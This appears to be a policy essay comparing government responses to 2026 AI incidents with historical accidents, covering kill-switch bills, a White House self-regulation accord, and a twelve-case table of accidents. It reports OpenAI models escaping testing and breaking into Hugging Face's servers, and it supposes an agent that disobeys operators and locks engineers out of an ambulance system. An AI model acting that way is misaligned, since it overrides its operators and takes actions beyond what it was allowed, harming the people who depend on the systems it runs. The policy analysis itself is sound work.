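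This would restrict AI rather than put it under state control. Officials could order a lab to stop but could not tell it what to build. The lab would keep the model's weights, and an order would require it to preserve them.

The bill would work well in the ambulance case. It counts an agent that disobeys its operator while running critical infrastructure as a loss of control, regardless of how many people die, so the secretary could have the model switched off that night without falsely claiming a foreign threat.

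A press release cites the July accident, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill counts all four kinds of incident only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. OpenAI could respond that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The prototype might also be exempt because OpenAI had never made it available to anyone. The sponsors could fix the bill's coverage with a one-sentence amendment.

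The official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu was still asking colleagues to support it in mid-September, and Congress has not passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Why Congress did not act

Senators twice tried to pass an AI safety bill in September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for a vote on a bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software for checking prescriptions, and proposed a committee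 to study the subject. Kennedy thought another study would only cause more delay. Lieu's version of the bill avoids Paul's objection because it covers only the largest developers.

On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a stronger bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set and enforce technical standards. Labs would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, blocked the bill, saying that it gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for independent judges.

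Since a single objection was enough to block each attempt, neither shows what most senators wanted. But the leaders who schedule votes were in no hurry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that several bills had support from both parties, but none had enough. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect anything to reach a vote soon. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the labs could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, and Trump called the whole issue a "hoax".

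The bills also differed in substance. One, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but would override state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the override. Another, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to make sure it continued. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department, rather than the national security agencies, to be in charge of safety, "out in the open where the public can see it".

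Surprisingly, some of the most prominent AI executives asked for regulation during these weeks, and the president and the speaker told them to handle the matter themselves. The electricity companies in 1979 had hoped to keep the regulator out of their offices. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes increasingly urgent warnings from the technology industry meeting "political intransigence" in Washington.

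It's reasonable to be suspicious of executives who ask for regulation while their companies lobby against particular rules, as OpenAI did in several states. But these executives could not have been the main obstacle in September, because the leaders of the House and the White House were opposed on principle to acting.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump hosted a group of technology executives for lunch. When a reporter asked afterwards why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

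Later that day the White House released a one-page document. According to Roll Call, it makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", lists specific steps, and says it may make sense over time to turn these into laws. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, and calls it a "self-regulatory framework". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the document. (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but Amazon did not sign. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), stresses that the commitments are voluntary.

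Trump put a task force in charge of carrying out the accord and called it the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary involved in the dispute with Anthropic, became a vice chair.

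In its first action, a response to the visa applications, the task force told the labs to report any rogue behaviour and put it right immediately. Gold called this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders said that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

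On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for the labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

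The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

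The White House said in its statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording clearly comes from the accidents, and it fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

### How the accord compares with INPO

The closest precedent is INPO, the institute that American electricity companies set up after Three Mile Island to inspect their own reactors.

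| | INPO | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Who started it** | The companies' chief executives, within two weeks of the accident | The White House and the companies, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure |
| **Who inspects** | One institute for the whole industry | An internal team and an auditor that each company hires |
| **What standard they apply** | The same ratings for every plant | Each company's minimum internal standards |
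| **Who puts pressure on a bad performer** | The institute and the other companies' executives | A committee of the company's own board, and the task force |
| **What a bad performer could lose** | Its insurance, which depended on membership | Nothing that anyone has announced |
| **Who can step in if it fails** | The NRC, which could close a reactor | No agency with a general power to withdraw an unsafe model |

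Under the accord, a lab that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can look for another auditor. This is a bigger weakness than the labs paying their own auditors, which critics might object to first. INPO was also funded by its members, but it still got a company's top executives replaced, and no single company could dismiss it. Each lab also has its own auditor, so nobody will be able to compare the six reports and say which company is worst, and INPO's "management by embarrassment" depended on that comparison.

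The electricity companies feared one another's accidents and had little to gain from them, because they mostly sold power in separate areas. Frontier labs share some of this fear, since a disaster at one could lead to harsh laws for the rest. But they compete for the same customers, so a lab may gain business when a rival has an embarrassing accident.

INPO also had the NRC behind it, as at Peach Bottom, while no comparable regulator backs the accord between the labs. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the industry should work out its own rules first and Congress could then make some of them compulsory.

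Tillis's plan has some merit. Federal officials also had the industry's help after Three Mile Island, and few people in Congress know how to contain a frontier model. But someone has to carry out the second half of the plan, and nobody in charge has promised to, so for now Schatz seems to have the stronger argument.

The accord does compare well with INPO on speed. INPO took nine months to open and most of a decade to show clear results. The labs should have their auditors less than six months after the attack. That speed has some value, because models change so fast that a slow institute would be close to useless.

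### Subpoenas, and a bill from Anthropic

The government had other ways to pressure the labs, as Trump reminded them in September when he posted that it already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation in the summer into whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would naturally ask whether the labs told customers the truth about how safe their products were, rather than whether the products should exist. Even so, Anthropic has warned investors that the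 investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

The commission's chairman is also helping to run the task force, so a lab that is slow to keep a voluntary promise will know that one of the officials it is letting down can send it a subpoena. This makes the accord stronger than its text suggests, but the added strength depends on who holds these jobs and whom they are unhappy with.

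Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates objected that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, that evaluators would not need a licence, and that some state laws would no longer apply (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Anthropic said the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

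Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because within a year officials had blacklisted it and then shut off its best product with a letter. But a standard of imminent catastrophe would be useless against most accidents. In the ambulance case, the harm would be over before anyone reached court, and the government would have to prove that another disaster was imminent. Lieu's bill seems better designed for accidents because it lets officials act first and argue afterwards, though Anthropic's proposal would give more protection against officials who invent an accident.

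### Outside the United States

The European Commission has enforcement powers and may soon use them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. It had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

The Commission could face much the same difficulty as Lieu's bill. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, and that a test inside a lab is research. If they are right, the Commission can fine a company over a model it sells but not over an unreleased one that attacks somebody during an experiment. The case would be an important test of the law, and it will probably take months. The accidents happened in July, so the Commission will have taken about five months to open the case.

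Other governments mostly issued declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

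Italy and Denmark responded to accidents that had contaminated their own territory. The Hugging Face incident caused no such contamination, so no government outside the United States had angry citizens demanding that it do something about an American company.

### Neither restriction nor control

AI work did not slow. On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer OpenAI models, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack, had never done so. Within five months of the attack, OpenAI had built models much better at hacking than the one it had failed to contain, and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

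Governments did not take over the labs either. The labs still own their models and decide what to train. The main American response up to December was self-regulation backed by the government, which belongs in the "little change" corner of the table at the start.

The government's response leans slightly towards control. It could have chosen any officials to deal with the labs, and it chose the director of national intelligence and a defence under secretary, the arrangement Trahan had argued against. Accident reports will go to Michael, whose department also wants to buy the models, and outsiders may never see the reports. The Cairo Review predicted a gradual nationalisation that would start with reporting duties like these and later require permission. The government doesn't have to take that next step, but doing so would be easy.

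The contrast with June is harder to explain. That month the Commerce Department had Fable 5 switched off although nobody had reported any harm, but it sent no letter in July after two models broke into a company. This may be partly because OpenAI had already shut down the prototype, and partly because the June order had been embarrassing and officials did not want to repeat it. But the two cases also suggest that this government worries more about what foreigners and criminals might do with a model than about what a model might do by itself.

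### What a small accident can predict

Governments may still act after a serious AI accident even though they shrugged off this one, which was much smaller than the accidents some legislators have said they would act on. Several of the bills specify how much harm would justify drastic action. Lieu and Moran set the threshold at ten deaths or $100 million of damage, and the July attack came nowhere near either. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should come back to Washington if a "catastrophic event" happened before the November election, but that otherwise the matter could wait until after the vote.

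Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet the government stopped licensing reactors for months, so a low death toll doesn't fully explain the response in 2026. Two things were different in 1979. Hundreds of thousands of people spent five days wondering whether to leave home, whereas the public heard about the Hugging Face incident only after it was over. The NRC could also pause licensing without a new law.

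The second difference would remain even after a much worse accident. More deaths would make Congress far more willing to create a regulator, but setting one up would take time. Until then, decisions would fall to the officials already in contact with the labs, who work mostly in intelligence and defence.

The public was uneasy about AI before anyone had been hurt. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. In September, Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same "Pro-Human" assembly in Washington. West Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been campaigning for about ten years before Chernobyl. If an AI accident happened in the next year or two, the American movement to slow AI would be much younger than that, but it would have supporters in both parties.

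## What decides between restriction and state control

The AI accidents of 2026 were too small to force governments to choose between restriction and state control, so older accidents are still the best guide to what drives that choice. Political scientists who study how accidents change policy have mostly looked at regulation and seldom at state control.

### How an accident changes policy

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at about the same time. Officials and companies usually know about a problem first and can decide how to present it. They lose this advantage when the news reaches everyone at once, and groups that already wanted change can use the event to push for it. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was sudden and deadly, but it could not become a focusing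 event while the Soviet public believed the official story that contaminated meat had caused the deaths.

Even a frightened government needs a proposal to enact. John Kingdon, another political scientist, divided policymaking into three "streams". *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes these as problems competing for attention, proposals from people inside and outside government, and the politics of the moment. Policy can change when the three come together in a short "policy window". Attention soon moves on, so people have to prepare their proposals in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most windows close before anyone uses them.

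Airport screening fits this account well, because GAO had compared four ways of organising it before the September 11 attacks. If Kingdon is right, the choice between restriction and control depends partly on which proposal is ready and who can carry it out. In July 2026 two members of Congress had a restriction ready, the AI Kill Switch Act, but they needed a majority in both houses. The security agencies were already talking to the labs and did not need a vote.

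In the book outline *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) set out to explain how industries as powerful as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco can lose. Institutions often protect such an industry through what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, in which a few officials and companies settle everything among themselves while the public thinks well of the product. Opponents who cannot win within this arrangement take the issue to other institutions.

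According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), the public was enthusiastic about nuclear power after the Second World War and left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a few congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns in licensing hearings, then in other committees, the courts and state governments. Each institution that took the concerns seriously made it easier to persuade the next. The Three Mile Island accident then entrenched a bad public image that had been forming for ten years.

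The licensing record supports this. Benson (2022) found that the regulatory burden on American reactors began to rise quickly around 1970. Liberal states were more likely to intervene in federal licensing cases, and the more a state intervened, the longer a licence took. When the accident happened, opponents of reactors therefore had several places to take their case, including licensing hearings, which were not available to people who objected to B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs.

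*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume of essays on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, compares responses in several rich democracies, which ranged from cosmetic gestures to new institutions and tighter standards. An earlier work by one of its editors, the historian Edward Balleisen, lists factors that seem to make a change significant: reforms that officials had already worked on but failed to pass, severe harm, obvious villains and victims, a sense that it could happen to "us", and repeated crises. That work, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), adds that the process often takes a decade or more.

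The list is sensible, but it was meant to explain how much regulation changes. It does not explain why Britain took over the owner of its railway tracks or why the US Navy kept its submarines.

### Twelve accidents compared

The table below compares twelve of the cases by the activity that went wrong, which may be only part of a larger programme. For example, the Windscale row covers running the two piles, and the Thule row covers flying armed bombers on patrol. A need is "high" if the government thought stopping the activity would seriously damage defence, energy supply or daily life. The opposition column counts only campaigns that existed before the accident. The table omits airport screening because hijackers caused that disaster deliberately.

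| Accident | Owner | Strategic need | Secrecy | Could an outsider refuse permission? | Substitute | Organised opposition | Feared rival | What happened to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Private | Medium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Shrank |
| Chernobyl: Italy | State | Low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ended |
| Chernobyl: France | State | High | No | No | No | Yes | No | Went on |
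| Chernobyl: Soviet Union | State | High | Brief | Later | No | No | No | Shrank, under tighter state control |
| Fukushima: Japan | Private | High | No | Yes | Costly | Yes, locally | No | Shrank, and the state took over the operator |
| Hatfield | Private | High | No | On paper | No | No | No | Went on, and the state took over |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | Private | Medium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Shrank for some months |
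| Windscale | State | Low | Partial | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ended |
| *Thresher* | State | High | No | No | No | No | Yes | Went on, under tighter state control |
| Palomares and Thule | State | Low | Partial | Abroad only | Yes | Weak | Yes | Ended |
| Dugway | State | Low | Brief | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Ended |
| Sverdlovsk | State | High | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Went on elsewhere |

Eight of the twelve activities ended or shrank. The next table shows how often that happened with and without each condition.

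| Condition | Ended or shrank where it was present | Ended or shrank where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| High need | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Lasting secrecy, full or partial | 2 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| An outsider who could refuse permission, at least in part | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Organised opposition beforehand | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Feared rival | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |

How badly the government needed an activity made the largest difference. Governments cut back every activity they could do without, but only a third of those they badly needed. Substitutes have no separate row because, in these cases, governments badly needed an activity exactly where they had no cheap substitute for it. An outsider's power to refuse made the next largest difference. Ownership and secrecy made almost no difference to the count, and fear of a rival made surprisingly little.

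Governments took or tightened control after four of the accidents: Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, Fukushima, Hatfield and the *Thresher*. In each case, the government badly needed the activity.

### Separating ownership from need

Three Mile Island and the *Thresher* differ in every column of the table except secrecy, so comparing them cannot show which factor decided the outcomes. Mixed cases are more useful for identifying it.

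Italy responded to Chernobyl by closing its nuclear reactors, while France kept its reactors, even though state-owned electricity companies produced nuclear power in both countries. Ownership therefore can't explain the different outcomes, but the need for nuclear power can, because France depended on its reactors and Italy hardly used them. Italians also got a referendum and the French did not, so the public's power to refuse nuclear energy may have mattered as well.

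In three of the military cases, governments gave up activities they no longer much wanted. Britain had newer reactors to make plutonium, the United States had missiles to replace its bomber patrols, and the US Army could manage without spraying nerve agent in the open. Governments gave up all three even though they owned them and feared the Soviet Union throughout. They kept the submarines, which were also state-owned and faced the same rival.

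Governments took over the private companies Railtrack and TEPCO, which provided services the public could not do without. BP stayed independent, even though its disaster killed more people than Railtrack's crash at Hatfield. But BP could also pay its bills, while the other two were running out of money, so these cases don't show whether governments stepped in because the public needed the service or because the company was failing. The same problem applies to the insurer AIG in the 2008 financial crisis. The US government took almost 80% of AIG, which was both close to collapse and so closely tied to the banks that officials were afraid to let it fail.

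Ownership affects what state control looks like. A government that already owns the technology can change its own procedures, as the Navy did with its submarines. If a company owns it, officials have to buy the company, rescue it or find a law that lets them give it orders.

An outsider's power to refuse matters most when the government wants to carry on. In the three high-need cases where no outsider could refuse (France, the *Thresher* and Sverdlovsk), the activity continued. In Japan the governors could refuse, and in the Soviet Union local people gradually gained that power, so both governments lost reactors they had wanted to keep. Hatfield is the exception, because a power to refuse has little effect unless someone wants to use it. Railtrack needed a licence, but nobody wanted to stop the trains.

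### What twelve cases cannot prove

If need had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of the less needed activities would be among the eight that ended or shrank. (There are 924 ways to pick six rows out of twelve, and in 28 of them every activity ended or shrank.) But the table tests six conditions, and the chance that at least one would fit the outcomes this well by luck is about one in six. Even that figure is too low, because anyone who fills in the cells already knows how each case ended, which can bias the entries.

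Judgments of need are especially vulnerable to hindsight. Some rows have independent evidence, such as nuclear power's share of France's electricity or the cut in bomber patrols before Palomares. For Dugway, the evidence that the Army could do without open-air spraying comes mostly from after the accident. President Carter thought in 1979 that the country could not do without nuclear power, so someone could reasonably call that need high. Three of the seven high-need activities and all five of the others would then have ended or shrunk. Balleisen questioned whether *Deepwater Horizon* led to more than cosmetic change. If that row became "went on", only five of the six less needed activities would have ended or shrunk. Either change would weaken the pattern but not remove it.

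The cases are not independent either. Three rows share one accident, and eight of the twelve involve nuclear technology. The cases are also accidents that people remember, so most accidents that changed nothing are missing. *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), describes the same difficulty. It says that the book studied crises after which some regulation typically did change, and that other crises, perhaps including American mass shootings, led to little change.

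The two strongest conditions still make sense for reasons that don't depend on the count of cases. It is harder for a government to give up a technology it needs, and someone with the power to refuse permission can block a technology without persuading the government. The questions for frontier AI are therefore whether governments need it and whether anyone can refuse permission for it.

### How much governments need frontier AI

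The US armed forces use frontier models every day. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had just spent six months trying to get rid of Claude, and it responded by bringing in more models from other labs.

Some of the labs' work for the military goes beyond office tasks. The Intercept sued for contract records that show how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The records also show that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Soldiers have good reasons to want a model that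 answers questions about explosives, but a customer that specifies how often a model may refuse is helping to decide how the lab builds it, which is a small step towards state control. Because refusals are one way labs try to prevent harm, an accident could leave officials wanting stricter models for safety and less strict ones for the military.

The economic need for AI is harder to judge because estimates of AI's contribution to the economy differ widely. The investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* credits AI investment with about 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points of American economic growth over three quarters. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market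 boom.

Apollo's headline figure seems to count all spending on computers and software, wherever they come from. Furman adjusts for imports, which make up most of the equipment and add nothing to American GDP, and for the other investment, such as housing, that higher interest rates hold back. His estimate leaves out any gains in productivity, which he thinks are still small, but it is the better guide to what the country would lose if the boom stopped. The loss would be roughly the same 0.6%, though it would come faster than the gain did. The United States could survive that loss, so AI is not yet as necessary to its economy as reactors were to France's.

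The stock market is a bigger political obstacle than GDP. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40% of the market now depends on expectations about AI. A president who restricted the labs might be blamed for a crash that hurt most Americans with a pension. Seizing a lab would frighten investors too, so falling share prices are an argument against both responses and in favour of letting the labs regulate themselves. The stock market was not a factor for hydrogen bombs, and was much less of one for reactors. The argument would be weaker after a very serious accident, because share prices would probably have fallen already.

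A government can find a substitute for one lab's model, even in the armed forces, but not for frontier models as a whole. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish the move about seven months after Hegseth blacklisted the company. A government could therefore restrict the lab that had the accident with fairly little loss, much as Britain closed the Windscale piles and made its plutonium elsewhere. But if the fault lay in a training method that every lab used, the government would have to restrict all of them or accept the danger.

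### Who could refuse

No American regulator licenses frontier models, and the Commerce Department's export-control letter in June was a temporary substitute for a licence. Europe has a regulator that can remove a model from the European market but can't stop training in the United States. AI looks much more like a submarine than a power station on the second strongest condition in the table.

The power to refuse may be stronger over buildings than over models. Cairney notes that state and local governments used planning laws to delay nuclear plants, and a data centre also needs land and permission to build. Axios reported that local opponents of data centres helped to lead the early campaign to slow AI. If they can persuade a local council to refuse permission, they have something like the power Suffolk County used against the Shoreham reactor. This resembles a tactic Baumgartner and Jones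 describe, in which people who get nothing from Congress take their objections elsewhere.

Local opponents would have less power over an AI company than they had over the Shoreham nuclear plant. A Long Island electricity company could not put its reactor in Texas, but an AI company can build data centres in another state or abroad and keep using the ones it already has. A misaligned agent would give local opponents another reason to object, but they could only slow the supply of computing power over several years and could not withdraw a model that had just hurt someone.

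Nuclear power had about twenty years of public enthusiasm, during which the industry built up protections. AI already has organised opponents from both parties, and they may have fewer protections to undo than the antinuclear movement had in the 1960s.

The AI industry also faces dissent from its own experts. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the wording.

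According to Cairney, a challenge to a policy monopoly works best when scientists inside the field already disagree and the press is already critical. Both conditions hold for AI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned because, he said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, Axios reported. By contrast, Sandia's engineers spent years warning officials in private about unsafe bombs.

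### What outsiders can see

Openness is one of the clearest differences between a lab and a weapons programme. Employees of frontier labs can sign petitions, resign with an explanation, and take calls from journalists. If a government moved their work into a classified programme, they could go to prison for describing an accident.

But often nobody outside a lab has used its most capable model. OpenAI announced in 2026 that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it had just put on sale, had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The public heard about this because OpenAI wanted people to know. The public might not have heard about a failure, and it first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Biddle's reporting also depended on a lawsuit just to get contracts, which are much less sensitive than safety records.

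How visible an AI accident is depends mostly on where it happens. If a model used by millions of people caused an ambulance service to fail, the public would know within hours, and the victims' families would hire lawyers. An accident with the same model inside a lab or an intelligence agency could stay hidden for months.

### The race with China

American officials use China as their main argument against slowing AI development. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026, "We can't pause," because the Chinese wouldn't. Officials talked about bombers and missiles the same way, and this makes AI look like a weapon.

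American leaders once talked about civilian reactors in the same way. According to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation, in the early 1950s they saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get it first. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that the "stakes are high". A quarter of a century later, Carter defended reactors mainly because of the price of oil. Fear of a rival does not protect a technology for ever, particularly if the technology turns out to matter less to national power than people expected. So far AI seems to be becoming more important to national power, since the newest models are much better at hacking than those of a year ago.

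The rivalry also gives customers of American AI labs a foreign substitute, which has no close parallel in nuclear power, since Pennsylvania's utilities could not have imported Soviet reactors after Three Mile Island. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that when American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its servers, it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman argues that banning Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. The case also shows that if American labs were restricted, their customers could download a Chinese model the same day.

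Rival countries can also agree to restrict a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1963 nuclear test ban. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want an agreement partly because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run in a data centre, unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, leaves no fallout for a rival to detect.

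### Power station, weapon or neither

Frontier AI resembles civilian nuclear power because it has private owners, paying customers and opponents who can object to the buildings it needs. An accident involving those customers would probably be public and hurt people who had no say in the risk. But frontier AI resembles a weapons programme in the conditions that mattered more in the twelve cases: the government badly wants it, the government has no substitute for it as a whole, and no outsider can refuse permission.

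In some ways AI resembles neither, since an intelligence agency and an ambulance service can use versions of the same model. Several labs offer close substitutes for each other, so the government could lose one of them without losing the technology. Nuclear technology also began under government control, whereas AI would have to move from private companies to the government. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) describes how a private nuclear power industry began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

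The 1954 act also shows the risk of putting an agency with other goals in charge of safety. It required the Atomic Energy Commission to make weapons, promote civilian reactors and protect the public from the dangers of both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The Atomic Energy Commission gave priority to weapons and promotion, and gradually lost the public's trust on safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the separate NRC, which could then stop licensing reactors after Three Mile Island. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has a similar mixture of jobs, since the labs' accident reports will go to Emil Michael, whose department asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses.

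## Predictions for a worse AI accident

Researchers and campaigners have published many predictions about how governments would respond to a serious AI accident. Some expect heavy restriction, some expect no useful response, and others expect the state to take control of AI. Most argue from one or two historical examples. Several wrote before the accidents of 2026, so their predictions can now be partly checked against how governments responded.

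### A company to blame

People who expect restriction usually argue, as lc did in 2022, that the public would have a company to blame. Just Security made a similar case in 2025, reporting that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed more nuclear power by 1984 and linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident almost certainly did not cause all of that fall, because American reactor orders had already collapsed and Csereklyei found no effect on construction starts across 31 countries.

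*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about a person who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame and whether each could have foreseen the outcome. A lab might therefore struggle to shift the blame to its customer. People would probably blame the company next, since nobody can fine or imprison a model, but the experiment can't show this because the story didn't mention the company that made the AI.

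The best reply is that whom the public blames doesn't determine what the government does. The British public blamed Railtrack for the Hatfield crash and the state took over its tracks, whereas Americans blamed BP for the oil spill and BP went on drilling. The size of the accident also matters. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* agreed that a large AI disaster would lead to strong regulation, but feared that small ones were more likely and would not. So far, AI accidents have been small and have not led to strong regulation.

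### No useful response

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its researchers doubt that an accident would persuade governments to do so, and explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that a superintelligence that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any accident that people survive will come from a weaker system. The labs could then blame the accident on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, for example, its maker could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. The labs also can't investigate accidents as engineers do. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to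 a particular kind of wire near a leaking pipe. A lab can't trace a model's misbehaviour to a specific cause like that, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

MIRI's main historical example is COVID. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in much of the world, although there is little of it and even the possibility of a leak might have led governments to ban it.

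Researchers who share this pessimism list eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. The table applies them to the ambulance failure.

| Condition | What it requires | The ambulance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It could plausibly happen | Yes, agents have already broken out of tests |
| Timely | Governments still have time to act | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
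| Sudden | People live through it as a single moment | Yes, it lasts nine hours |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought possible | Partly, after months of news about rogue agents |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Yes, the engineers saw the agent lock them out |
| Backlash | It turns people against developing more AI | Against this lab, but perhaps not against AI |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Partly, since the AI Kill Switch Act could stop the model but not the training of the next one |

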